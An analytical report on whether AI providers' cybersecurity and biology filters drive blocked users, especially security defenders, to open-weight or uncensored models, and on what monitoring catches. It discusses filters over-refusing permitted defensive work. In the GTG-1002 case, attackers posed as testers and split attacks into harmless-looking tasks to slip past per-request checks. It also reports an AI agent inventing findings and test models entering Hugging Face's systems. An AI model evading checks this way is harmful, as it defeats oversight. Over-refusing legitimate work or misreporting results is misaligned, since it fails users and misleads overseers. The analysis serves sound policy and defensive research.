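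Price is a more likely explanation than Fable 5's strict filters for much of the June rise in open-weight use on Vercel's router. Fable 5 came out that month, but the public could use it for only about three days of it. Open-weight models made up under 4 percent of spending on the router, so the other models cost, on average, about ten times as much per token. DeepSeek's models alone accounted for 22.6 percent of all tokens, or more than three-quarters of the open-weight total if all of those models were open-weight. The router serves applications of every kind, and Vercel's totals don't separate security work from the rest.

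On OpenRouter, another such service, open-weight models were already ahead of closed ones before Fable 5's filters existed. By early June they generated 69.1 percent of the tokens that could be attributed to either type, according to Tunguz, an investor who analysed OpenRouter's data. Vercel's figure for roughly the same period was 29 percent, which shows how much these shares depend on who the customers are.

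Tunguz also found that demand for open-weight models jumps whenever a new one comes out, because developers try it. So GLM-5.2 would have climbed the charts in June and July even if hosted models had refused no requests. AsiaOne attributes the model's popularity in Silicon Valley to coding and agent abilities that nearly match those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at a lower price.

Router figures also miss users who move to unmonitored models on their own hardware, because their requests no longer pass through a router. If a developer who used Claude through OpenRouter switched to running Kimi K3 at home, OpenRouter would see only a drop in traffic.

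Download counts are a poor measure of how many people run models themselves. One download may serve thousands of employees, and an automated system may download the same file every time it starts a new machine. Download counts also don't show what people were using before.

Security companies have found another way to observe self-run models. Carrier Management (2026) reports that SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying thousands of computers running open-source language models. The companies were looking for machines that criminals could take over. They presumably found only machines reachable from the internet, so private servers would not appear. If they repeated the scan regularly, a sudden rise in the number of machines after a filter change would be a clue that blocked users had moved to open-weight models. Researchers would still need to ask the owners why they had set the machines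 up.

### Why people run models locally

The best evidence on motives comes from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own machines. For *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), Lee, Howison and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written there between March 2023 and January 2025. Software sorted the posts into 56 topics, and the researchers chose 23 relevant to their questions. They selected 134 of the most discussed posts in these topics, by the paper's main count, and 2,270 comments for close reading. One researcher labelled the themes and discussed them regularly with the rest of the team.

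Members valued control over their data and tools. One didn't want to send code and documents to an American company, and another used a model in therapy and had to keep it local to protect patients' privacy. Others complained that providers had broken their workflows by changing hosted models without notice, whereas a local model behaves the same way until its owner replaces it.

Members disagreed about whether local models save money. One calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home used $20 of electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest hosted service. Another worked out that an Apple laptop would have to run a small model at full capacity for six years to pay for itself. Local models are cheap for people who already own the hardware or have large batches of simple work, but for occasional use they can cost more than a hosted model.

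Some members did object to filters as paternalistic, and one compared a restricted model to a knife too dull to cut. But the uses Lee and colleagues describe under this heading are horror stories and erotic role-play, not computer security.

| Theme | Times coded | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Tinkering | 284 | 219 instances concern building tools |
| Cost | 144 | 54 concern economies of scale, which can favour hosted models |
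| Privacy | 129 | 22 weigh privacy against convenience |
| Role-play | 42 | 24 defend it |
| Censorship | 34 | 26 argue that models shouldn't be censored |
| Robustness | 28 | 24 concern reliability |

The researchers coded censorship about a quarter as often as either cost or privacy. These counts don't show how many people held each view. The cost count, for instance, includes arguments against running models locally. The researchers also chose heavily discussed posts, and a talkative member could add to a theme several times. The table does show that people had many reasons other than refusals to run models locally.

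A forum of enthusiasts cannot provide a switching rate, because nearly everyone there is already interested in local models, and people who were blocked but stayed with a hosted model have little reason to join. Suppose 1,000 members run local models and 300 of them say that filters made them switch. Those 300 would be 10 percent of blocked users if 3,000 people had been blocked, but 0.1 percent if 300,000 had been, and researchers could not tell from the forum which was true. They would need to start with people who were blocked and follow what they did next.

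The study also predates the filters that security staff now complain about. Members said in 2023 and 2024 that local models were hard to install and generally less capable than hosted ones, but in security the difference in ability has since shrunk a great deal. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could in April. They work at Anthropic, which has no commercial reason to praise a competitor, although the finding supports the company's warnings about proliferation.

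A stronger open-weight model gives blocked defenders a better alternative, but it also attracts people who were never blocked. So as these models improve, a rise in their use becomes weaker evidence that refusals are causing users to move.

The interviews with security operations staff suggest that privacy matters to professionals too, as it did to Hugging Face. All but one participant distrusted the companies that provide language models, and almost all thought that hosting a model on their own premises would easily prevent leaks. A security team may therefore have wanted a local model for years before a refusal prompted it to install one. The refusal would explain when the team switched, but it might have switched a few months later anyway.

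Convenience can lead staff to evade their organisation's restrictions and use a hosted model rather than an open-weight one. One security chief in the interviews said that employees forwarded company data to their private email accounts so they could put it into ChatGPT.

### The census of uncensored models

If blocking drives users away, some should end up with uncensored models, because ordinary open-weight models may also refuse their requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Keyword searches and checks of known producers found 17,727 candidate repositories. A language model classified 3,471 of these as original uncensored models and 8,164 as compressed copies that run on ordinary computers.

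10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for software that uses these models and found 1,643 applications. General chatbots made up 37 percent, and security tools and document processing 16 percent each. The classifier labelled 25 percent as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or producing malware. It labelled the rest ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

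The 16 percent amounts to 257 security tools, but this is not a count of defenders who switched to open-weight models after being wrongly blocked. The census classifies function and intent separately, so a security tool can also be malicious, and the published figures don't show how many are. Any attackers who built such tools after a hosted model refused to help them were correctly blocked. However, the census would miss companies' private tools, which probably account for most professional use.

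The census also counts repositories rather than people. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) in total, or roughly seven each. Many were probably small personal projects, though a few may have had thousands of users. No one checked the classifier's labels by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate, so even the 25 percent figure is approximate.

The timing of the growth is more informative. Developers created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The number began to climb faster in mid-2025, as Ollama matured. Ollama lets a user install a model from its catalogue with a single command. The supply of uncensored models surged only later, from about 89 original models a month before November 2025 to about 338 after a new tool made them easier to produce.

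Application builders were therefore responding more to easy installation than to a larger choice of models. About 43 percent of the applications mention Ollama in their documentation, compared with 14 percent that mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family of models powers 30 percent of the applications, largely because Ollama offers it by default.

This pattern is evidence that recent filters were not the main cause. Growth accelerated almost a year before Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with its new classifier, and about a year before Fable 5. The census ended three months before Fable 5 came out, so it doesn't cover reactions to that model's filters. Developers in 2025 may, however, have been reacting to earlier models' trained refusals.

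Even if more people use local models because they have become easier to install, blocking may also be a cause. Suppose refusals annoy 1,000 programmers, but only 50 know how to set up a local model. Once installation takes a single command, 300 of them might do it. The number of local users would rise sixfold when installation became easier, with no change in the filters, but none of these programmers would have switched without the refusals.

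Some people also choose an uncensored model for reasons unrelated to hosted filters. A firm might install an ordinary open-weight model for privacy, find that it refuses to analyse malware, and replace it with an uncensored version. That firm would appear in the census even though no hosted model had blocked it. Some people also use uncensored models through a hosted service instead of running them at home. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to many models, hosts several uncensored ones, and 77 of the GitHub repositories use either its service or a model it commissioned.

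### How to test whether blocking is the cause

Researchers could compare two groups' use of open-weight models before and after a provider changes a filter that affects only one group. Use will also change for other reasons, including new releases and lower prices. If those reasons affect both groups equally, the difference between the groups' changes in use is the effect of the filter. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In the following invented example, a provider tightens its cybersecurity filter. The figures are shares of each group's AI requests.

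| Group | Blocked, before and after | Sent to open-weight models, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Security analysts | 5% → 25% | 20% → 32% |
| Other programmers | 1% → 3% | 18% → 25% |

The analysts' use of open-weight models rose by 12 percentage points, but the other programmers' use rose by 7 points with hardly any additional blocking, so the estimated effect of the filter is 5 points. Blocks rose by 20 points among the analysts and 2 points among the others, a difference of 18 points. Dividing 5 by 18 gives about 0.28, so about 28 additional requests went to open-weight models for every 100 additional blocks, compared with an estimate of 60 from the analysts' data alone.

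The method fails if the groups' use was already diverging before the filter change, so researchers would need several months of earlier data to check for similar trends. They would also have to choose the filter change carefully.

June 2026 is a poor month for testing whether blocked users move to open-weight models, because the government's action against Fable 5 and the release of GLM-5.2 both happened then. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, as saying the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". A team that switched in June may have done so because it feared losing access to American models altogether, whether or not a filter had ever blocked it. Testing from 1 July, when the classifier became stricter, is little better, because the only earlier data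 on Fable 5 come from its three days in June. The Hugging Face story also gave defenders another reason to try GLM-5.2 from the middle of July.

The change on 7 August is a cleaner test, because Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier without releasing a new model. Researchers could compare clinicians, who now get more help, with virologists, whose questions still trigger the fallback. If blocking had pushed clinicians to open-weight models, their use of those models should have fallen relative to the virologists'. Finding no change would be harder to interpret, since people who have already bought hardware and learned to use it may not switch back.

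For security work, the September release of Fable 5.1 offers a better comparison, because Anthropic then let all users search for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. People who analyze source code and people who analyze compiled programs got the new model at the same time, so its greater ability should matter less to the comparison. Because many people do both, researchers would have to compare tasks instead of people. They would also need to confirm that blocks on source code fell, because Opus 5.5's filter still stopped about half of the code analysis jobs in CyberDualEval. GLM-5.3 came out around the same time and could distort the result if it is much better at one of the two tasks.

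Data on where blocked users go would have to come from the users' side, since a provider can see that a customer has left but not where they went. Cisco Talos already advises organisations to monitor how often models refuse their requests. A gateway that handles both hosted and local models could also record whether, in the hour after a refusal, the user rewords the request, tries another provider, sends it to a local model or gives up. Even without a comparison group, these logs would show for the first time what share of blocked requests go to each destination.

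If the change in the share of requests going to open-weight models typically differs by 15 percentage points between firms, the study would need about 140 firms in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point effect. OpenAI's verified access scheme alone probably includes enough firms, but many would hesitate to share records of their security work.

A provider willing to cooperate could run a stronger test by randomly choosing which new customers get a looser filter first. New customers suit this test because most haven't yet set up a local alternative. Nobody would face a stricter filter than today's. After six months, researchers would compare how many customers in each group had started using open-weight models, counting those who run the models themselves separately from those who use another company's servers.

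## What displacement research in other fields found

*Displacement* occurs when a restriction moves an activity elsewhere instead of ending it. Nobody has yet tested for it among blocked AI users, but researchers have looked for it after Reddit closed forums, after US states restricted pornography sites and after a drug company made its pills harder to abuse. In some cases they found little displacement, and in others enough to cancel the restriction's benefit.

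How much harm remains depends on two quantities. Let *k* be the share of the activity that continues elsewhere, and *d* how harmful it is there compared with before. The harm that remains, as a share of the original harm, is

*k* × *d*.

If 40 percent of an activity continues elsewhere and becomes twice as harmful, 80 percent of the original harm remains. If it becomes three times as harmful, the restriction has increased total harm by 20 percent, even though most of the activity has stopped. The threshold rule's chance of substitution, *s*, plays much the same role as *k* but doesn't account for any change in how harmful the activity is.

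### Activity that shrinks when it moves

In 2015 Reddit, a site of user-run forums, banned several forums for harassment. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, studied two of them, one for ridiculing fat people and a smaller one for racist abuse. They selected everyone who had posted in either forum at least five times, 22,211 people in the first and 3,347 in the second. They paired each person with a similar user of other forums, matching them on account age, number of posts and the scores other users had given their comments.

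After the bans, 21 percent of the first forum's users stopped posting anywhere on Reddit, compared with 10 percent of their matches. For the racist forum, the figures were 19 and 16 percent. The users who remained on Reddit posted about as much as their matches, but their language changed. The researchers listed words typical of each forum, then picked out those used mainly as hate speech. The gap in how often the banned forums' users and their matches used these words shrank by 91 percent for the first forum and 81 percent for the racist forum. With the full list, the gap for the racist forum shrank by 59 percent. Many users moved to other Reddit forums, but hate speech in those forums did not rise significantly.

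Some of this drop follows from the closures themselves, because people could no longer write in the places where they had used these words most. The result shows that they did not simply carry on elsewhere on Reddit, but not what they did on other sites. Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that the ban may have moved the behaviour there. An AI provider that counts fewer suspicious requests after tightening a filter likewise cannot tell from that count whether users took their requests elsewhere.

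In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied two other Reddit forums, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Both communities set up their own websites when Reddit took action against them. The researchers collected posts from the 120 days before and the 120 days after each move, fitted a trend line to each period, and measured the gap between the two lines on the day of the move. By this measure, daily posts fell by 55 percent in the Trump community and 73 percent in the incel community.

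The paper's raw totals for the same periods look quite different:

| Community | Posts before | Posts after | Users before | Users after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 80,002 | 38,510 |
| Incels | 358,000 | 411,000 | 18,088 | 2,270 |

The incels posted more in the four months after the move than in the four months before it. The trend lines show a steep fall because they compare the new website with the size the fast-growing Reddit forum seemed to be reaching. Posting on the Trump site rose again after an initial fall, perhaps partly because of the protests after George Floyd's killing in May 2020. The number of users fell much more clearly, by about half in the Trump community and about seven-eighths among the incels.

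The people who moved were mostly those who had posted the most. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 8,651 usernames that appeared on both the Trump forum and its successor, and 286 that appeared on both the incel forum and its successor. On average, these users posted less after the move.

The Trump community did become more hostile. The researchers used an automated toxicity score on posts that mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as Democrats and leftists. The share of these posts that were toxic jumped by 42 percent at the move. It also rose by about a third among the matched users, so the increase did not happen just because milder members stayed behind. The incels' toxicity did not change significantly. The Trump community's toxicity may have increased because Reddit's moderation no longer held such posts back.

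For the Trump community, the trend lines give a *k* of 0.45, so with a *d* of 1.42, toxic posting would fall to about 64 percent of its earlier level. The raw totals give a *k* of 0.90, and toxic posting would rise to about 128 percent. The 128 percent estimate is probably too high, because posts about these targets became rarer after the move and the toxic share later drifted down. Still, the comparison shows that measured activity can fall by half while it remains unclear whether harm fell at all.

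Research on crime gives more encouraging results. Situational crime prevention tries to make a particular crime harder in a particular place, for example with better locks or lighting. Critics often object that offenders will just move elsewhere. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such projects that made it possible to check for displacement, with 574 observations in total. Twenty-six percent of the observations showed signs of displacement. Twenty-seven percent showed the opposite, a fall in types of crime or in places that the project had not targeted, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

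According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the 26 percent is the share of observations that two reviewers recorded as consistent with displacement, not the share of crime that moved, and it is only a general guide. An observation in which one burglary in 20 moved would count the same as one in which nearly all did. The Center also notes that displacement, where it occurs, tends to be smaller than the reduction in crime the project achieved.

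In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd suggest that benefits spread because offenders don't know how far the added risk extends, so they avoid more places than they need to. Offenders may also misjudge whether the crime is still worth the effort.

These evaluations are less reassuring when applied to AI models. A burglar deterred by new locks on one street has to find another suitable street, so researchers can check whether burglaries rose nearby. Someone blocked by a hosted model can download an open-weight model from anywhere, and researchers have no neighbouring district in which to look for a rise.

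### Restrictions that most of the activity survives

Since 2023, 25 US states have required pornography websites to verify that their visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest, blocked everyone in nearly all of these states, including adults. Its two biggest competitors ignored the laws. Users could switch to a competitor or use a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location by routing their traffic through a computer somewhere else.

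Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google searches to estimate the effects of state age-verification laws. They compared states that passed a law with a weighted mix of states that had not, with the weights chosen to match earlier search trends. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest compliant site were 51 percent lower than the comparison predicted. Searches for the largest noncompliant site were 48.1 percent higher, and searches for VPN services were 23.6 percent higher. The researchers had registered their main analysis in advance, and 3,200 estimates made with different methods were consistent with their predictions.

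The first two figures are percentages of different starting points, so they don't show that nearly everyone switched sites. Google also publishes search data only on a relative scale, with no breakdown by age. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), the published version of the study, strengthens the method somewhat by showing that searches for these sites closely track the number of visits. But a search for a VPN doesn't show what the person used it for.

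*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) used much better data. The research company Comscore had recorded browsing on about 550,000 computers and phones with their owners' consent. Comscore knew each device's home location, so a VPN did not hide where its owner lived. The researchers compared browsing in states that Pornhub had blocked with browsing in states it had not yet blocked, to estimate what happened to the time people had previously spent on the 25 most popular pornography sites.

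| What happened to the time | Hours, of every 100 | Share of the time on sites that restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| It was already on sites that ignored the laws | 50 | Not applicable |
| It stayed on restricted sites, mostly through VPNs | 30 | 59% |
| It moved to sites that ignored the laws | 10 | 21% |
| It stopped | 10 | 21% |

People were already spending half of the time on sites that ignored the laws, so that half was never affected. About four-fifths of the affected time continued in some form, so *k* was about 0.8. The researchers found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25.

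The two studies agree fairly closely where they overlap. Time on Pornhub fell by 54 percent, close to the 51 percent drop in searches, while time on the largest site that ignored the laws rose by about a third. The search data alone would mislead about where people went, because Google locates searchers by their internet address and so cannot reliably count VPN users in their home states. Brown and colleagues found that VPNs preserved about three times as many hours as went to competing sites.

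The browsing data also have limitations. They leave out private browsing windows, in which people presumably view a lot of pornography, and 87 percent of the devices were desktop computers, although most visits to Pornhub come from phones. The researchers inferred VPN use from the time people still spent on blocked sites, but people may have spent some of that time reading the notice that the site was unavailable. The researchers think this amount was small. They followed people for only about two months after each block.

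The preference for VPNs may be the most useful part of this result for AI. Many more people used a VPN to keep visiting the site they already liked than switched to a competitor. If blocked AI users behave similarly, they will try to get the same hosted model to answer, for example by rewording the request, before they install another model. A study that counted only moves to open-weight models would then miss most of what blocked users do. A study that counted everyone who uses open-weight models would overcount, because some of them already used those models, just as some visitors to the sites that ignored the laws already used those sites.

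### A substitute that cancels the benefit

An OxyContin pill contains a large dose of an opioid painkiller, which it releases over 12 hours when swallowed whole. People who crushed the pill could snort or inject the entire dose at once, which made it one of the most widely abused drugs in the United States. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that is hard to crush or dissolve. Patients who swallowed the pills whole still got their pain relief, so the restriction had few false positives.

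The abuse-deterrent version of OxyContin introduced in 2010 reduced misuse of the drug, which fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014 in a national survey. Over the same years, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after staying roughly level for a decade.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, tested whether the new pill had caused the rise in heroin deaths. The change was national, which left no unaffected state for comparison, so they compared states with high and low OxyContin misuse, expecting a larger effect where misuse had been more common. Before 2010, heroin death rates were nearly the same in both groups and followed nearly the same trend. Afterwards they rose much faster in the high-misuse states. For each percentage point by which the new pill reduced OxyContin misuse, heroin deaths rose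 by 3.1 per 100,000. They estimate that the change could explain as much as 80 percent of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found no net effect on total overdose deaths.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached the same conclusion with a different method. They used monthly data to find when each trend changed direction. Shipments of oxycodone, the drug's active ingredient, stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the following month. None of the seven other opioids they checked showed a similar downturn at that time. Heroin deaths grew most in states where heroin had already been easier to get and people had used more oxycodone. In the short run, a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the reformulated pill prevented.

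Not everyone accepts that the new pill was the main cause. Alpert and colleagues cite a 2016 review arguing that heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. They agree that heroin deaths had increased slightly since 2007, but say this does not explain the sudden acceleration in 2010. Their 80 percent figure is less certain than the finding that the pill contributed, because it extrapolates from differences between states to the whole country. But the two studies use different comparisons and agree on the timing and the lack of a net benefit.

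Displacement can cancel a restriction's benefit even if most people don't switch. Alpert and colleagues describe a survey of 153 OxyContin users in which 33 percent said they had replaced the drug with others. Of that group, 70 percent had switched to heroin, or about 23 percent of everyone surveyed. Only 3 percent had stopped abusing drugs. The sample was small and not random, so it can't be used to estimate *k* nationally. But if, hypothetically, a quarter of users switched to a drug four times as deadly, *k* × *d* would be 1 and the restriction would save no lives overall.

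### What makes a blocked AI user likely to move

These studies disagree mainly because the people in them faced different choices. Four conditions account for much of the difference in findings, and they imply different levels of displacement for security professionals and casual users.

Displacement is most likely when the substitute is close to the original. A competing pornography site offers much the same videos, but a banned Reddit forum's new website lacks the crowd that made Reddit worth visiting. For a security professional, a strong open-weight model is often a close substitute, as GLM-5.2 was for Hugging Face. It is a worse substitute when someone is looking for flaws that only the newest hosted model can find.

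When a chatbot blocks a casual user's question about a virus, the user has an even closer substitute in another hosted chatbot, which takes seconds to open and will probably answer. The user might therefore switch providers but keep using hosted models.

How easy it is to switch also matters, and in some of these cases someone had made it easier in advance. The Trump forum's moderators had a backup website ready months before they needed it, promoted it on Reddit, and let people reserve their old usernames. Hugging Face's guide to preparing a local model and Ollama's single-command installation similarly make it easier for AI users to switch.

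Most of the remaining costs are upfront, so they matter less to someone who is blocked often. Suppose that buying hardware and setting up a capable local model costs $5,000, that each block costs the user $20, and that the local model would have done the job equally well. Ignoring running costs, the purchase pays for itself after 250 blocks. A malware analyst blocked five times a day would reach that point in ten working weeks, while a casual user blocked twice a year would need 125 years. The casual user could instead install a small model on an existing laptop for almost nothing, but would probably get worse answers.

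The analyst may also need the employer's permission. If approval takes three months, a study that ends two months after the block would miss the move.

People are also more likely to move if they need something badly enough to look for it elsewhere. Someone dependent on opioids will try hard to replace a lost supply, whereas a burglar may lose interest when an easy target disappears. Security work is closer to the first case, because an analyst who finds malware on a client's network has to learn what it does. But the analyst needs the result, not a particular model, and could read the code by hand. A casual user curious about how ransomware spreads may ask about something else instead.

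The American Economic Association quotes Alpert as saying that reducing the underlying demand for opioids by treating addiction may work better than disrupting the supply of one drug. AI providers have no similar way to reduce demand from defenders, who need help because their systems are attacked. Providers can only meet that demand or leave it to someone else.

The fourth condition, the danger of the substitute, affects the harm that follows a move more than the likelihood of moving. Heroin was more dangerous to the person who switched, but an open-weight model on private hardware is not obviously more dangerous to a competent analyst, and it keeps confidential data in-house. A casual user who picks an uncensored model and can't tell when its advice is bad may be in more danger. The danger to everyone else depends on what the user does with the model and on whether anyone would have noticed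 misuse on the hosted one.

These conditions suggest that the people who move to local models will mostly be a fairly small group of professionals who are blocked often, have hardware and can choose their own tools. Casual users are far more numerous, but most will probably reword the question, try another chatbot or give up. None of the studies justifies applying its rate to AI users. The pornography study's *k* of 0.8, for example, comes from a setting where substitutes were free, nearly identical and a click away.

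### When the people who move were never the target

Most of these studies follow people who were doing what the restriction was meant to stop. The banned forums' users had been posting abuse, and the OxyContin users had been crushing pills. The AI users in question are largely people the filter was never meant to stop, such as incident responders and programmers. A burglary prevention project has worked when a burglar gives up, but a defender who gives up may leave a flaw open. Moving to another model can therefore be better than giving up, both for the defender and for the people whose systems depend on the work.

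The formula above measures how much of an original harm remains, but honest users were doing no harm. Blocking them prevents none, whatever *k* is, so a provider can justify those blocks only by the attackers it stops at the same time. If 99 of every 100 blocked users are honest, researchers who studied where all 100 went would learn almost nothing about whether the filter had reduced attacks. They would have to track the attackers separately, which is hard because attackers seldom answer surveys.

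Diffusion of benefits can also harm legitimate users. In Clarke and Weisburd's account, offenders avoid more places than they need to because they don't know where the risk ends. After being blocked, an honest programmer may likewise stop asking about patches and firewalls, even though the provider's policy allows those questions. The provider would then see fewer false positives in its data, because the programmer had stopped sending the requests that used to trigger them.

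A defender who switches to an open-weight model risks much less than a drug user who switches to heroin, because downloading the model is generally legal, while buying heroin can mean prison. But some honest users don't need to switch, because they can get the restriction lifted by proving who they are, which a burglar can't do.

The pornography laws come closest to the AI case, because the browsing data covered only adults and the laws were meant to protect children. Four-fifths of the affected time continued even among these adults, whom the laws had not targeted. The effect on minors is less clear, because Brown and colleagues had no data on them and the indirect evidence was contradictory. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, which suggests that teenagers would also get around a block. But the drop was larger on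 desktop computers in homes with children than on those in homes without. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), adults' VPN use has risen significantly in some places, but there is no corresponding evidence for children.

Banking offers a second comparison. Under pressure to prevent money laundering, some banks have dropped whole categories of customers they consider risky, such as companies that send migrants' earnings home and charities that work in war zones. Most of these customers are honest, but checking each one costs the bank more than the account earns. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, warned in 2014 that closing accounts wholesale could push people into less regulated or unregulated channels, such as carrying cash across a border. The bank can then report that it has reduced its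 risk, even though the authorities see less of the money.

Banks have incentives like those of an AI provider that faces serious consequences for a missed attack and hardly any for a needless block. But the banking evidence shows account closures more clearly than what customers do next. World Bank surveys in 2015 confirmed that many money transfer companies had lost bank accounts. Researchers can't use the number of closed accounts to estimate how much money moved into informal channels, because informal payments leave few records. They have the same problem with open-weight models run on private hardware.

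Neither comparison shows how many honest people would accept an identity check instead of moving. Pornhub mostly didn't offer one, so the 80 percent figure measures how adults responded to being blocked. In Louisiana, however, Pornhub stayed open to visitors who verified their age through an outside service. Comparing Louisiana with the states that Pornhub blocked would show how many adults verify, how many use a VPN anyway and how many go to a site that doesn't check age. Defenders who can apply for verified access face a similar choice, although their employers may make it for them.

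## What oversight is lost when users leave

The amount of oversight lost when customers move to unmonitored models depends on what providers catch by monitoring their users and on whether the users who leave are the ones worth monitoring.

### What monitoring has caught

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. Claude Code did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work, while the operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as going from scouting a network to breaking into it.

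Checks on single requests did not stop the campaign. The operators posed as testers from legitimate security firms, and their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. They mostly used standard open-source penetration testing tools. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The company then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, and later improved its cybersecurity classifiers.

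A record of many requests can expose an attack that no single request would. The provider detected this attack only after some break-ins had succeeded. But if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider could have noticed them, and the victims would have had to find the intrusions themselves.

Providers sometimes learn about activity elsewhere. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how investigators searched for a hashtag mentioned in the status report and found matching posts on several platforms, which few people had seen. The user's other documents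 described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI banned the user's account.

The refusal evidently didn't stop the campaign. OpenAI found out about it only because the user kept coming back for help with paperwork. If the user had never returned after the refusal, OpenAI's records would have shown only one rejected request.

Providers also use these records to improve their filters. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and gives each a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100 although it used only 30 known attack techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. It stood out because its software let Claude chain those techniques together with little human help. Anthropic has since extended its detection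 to behaviour associated with high scores, and is developing ways to recognise attacks that an agent carries out largely by itself.

Monitoring also misses some misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The attacker's traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners. By Anthropic's count, the attacker targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. In another case, Anthropic began reviewing a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators. Providers can publish only the cases they find, so their reports don't show what share of misuse they miss.

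### What honest users contribute

When defenders leave, a provider mostly loses its knowledge of what normal security work looks like. Few defenders misuse the model, so their departure removes little misuse. One exception is an attacker in Anthropic's September report, a suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group, who claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties from two of the companies the attacker had broken into and extorted.

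A provider needs to know how honest customers behave to interpret suspicious behaviour. In Guru and colleagues' data, the clearest mark of a high-risk account was lateral movement, which is moving from one compromised machine to others. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Penetration testers also move between machines, with permission. Anthropic had banned every account in the study, so the data can't show how many honest customers do the same.

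Overblocking can produce data that seem to justify it. Suppose that, alongside those 54 accounts, 400 honest ones used Claude for lateral movement. About 12 percent of these accounts would then be malicious. If filters drove away 360 of the honest users, the share would rise to 57 percent, although the number of attackers hadn't changed. A provider applying the threshold rule would now have better grounds for blocking lateral movement. The 40 remaining honest users would probably face more blocks, and some of them would leave too.

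In the same example, losing honest users would help the provider in one way, because its investigators would have 94 suspicious accounts to check instead of 454. An attacker posing as a penetration tester would also have fewer real testers to hide among. Existing attackers could therefore be easier to find, but the filter could become less fair to everyone who stays. Verified access limits the damage by giving the provider a group of known testers to learn from. Those testers work mostly for established firms, though, and their habits may differ from those of freelancers and students.

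Users who leave also stop reporting errors. If a classifier wrongly blocks one kind of malware analysis and everyone who does that work goes elsewhere, the provider may never hear about the problem. Hugging Face did share its experience with the providers after switching to GLM-5.2, but its story made international news, so it had more reason to do so than most companies.

Some of the lost oversight protects the users themselves. OpenAI's monitor can pause an agent that seems to be exceeding its authority, but someone who runs a model on their own has no such check unless they install one. Agents make mistakes in security work. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work. A defender's agent could make a similar error and disable the wrong accounts during an incident.

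It's unclear how many of these mistakes a provider's monitor would catch, since an agent can act on a false finding without exceeding its authority. OpenAI's supervision of its own test also failed to keep its models out of Hugging Face's systems in July. A firm running an open-weight model can replace much of the protection a provider's monitor offers by requiring a person to approve every destructive command, but it has to think of doing so before something goes wrong.

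### Degrees of monitoring

How much oversight remains after a move to an open-weight model depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who can keep records | Who can cut off the user | Who can connect attacks on different organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model on its provider's servers | The provider | The provider | The provider, for its own users |
| Open-weight model on a commercial host's shared machines | The host | The host | The host, if it looks |
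| Open-weight model on dedicated rented machines | The customer, and perhaps the host | The customer, or the host by ending the rental | Usually nobody |
| Open-weight model on a company's own servers | The company | The company | Nobody |
| Open-weight model on a private laptop | The user | Nobody | Nobody |

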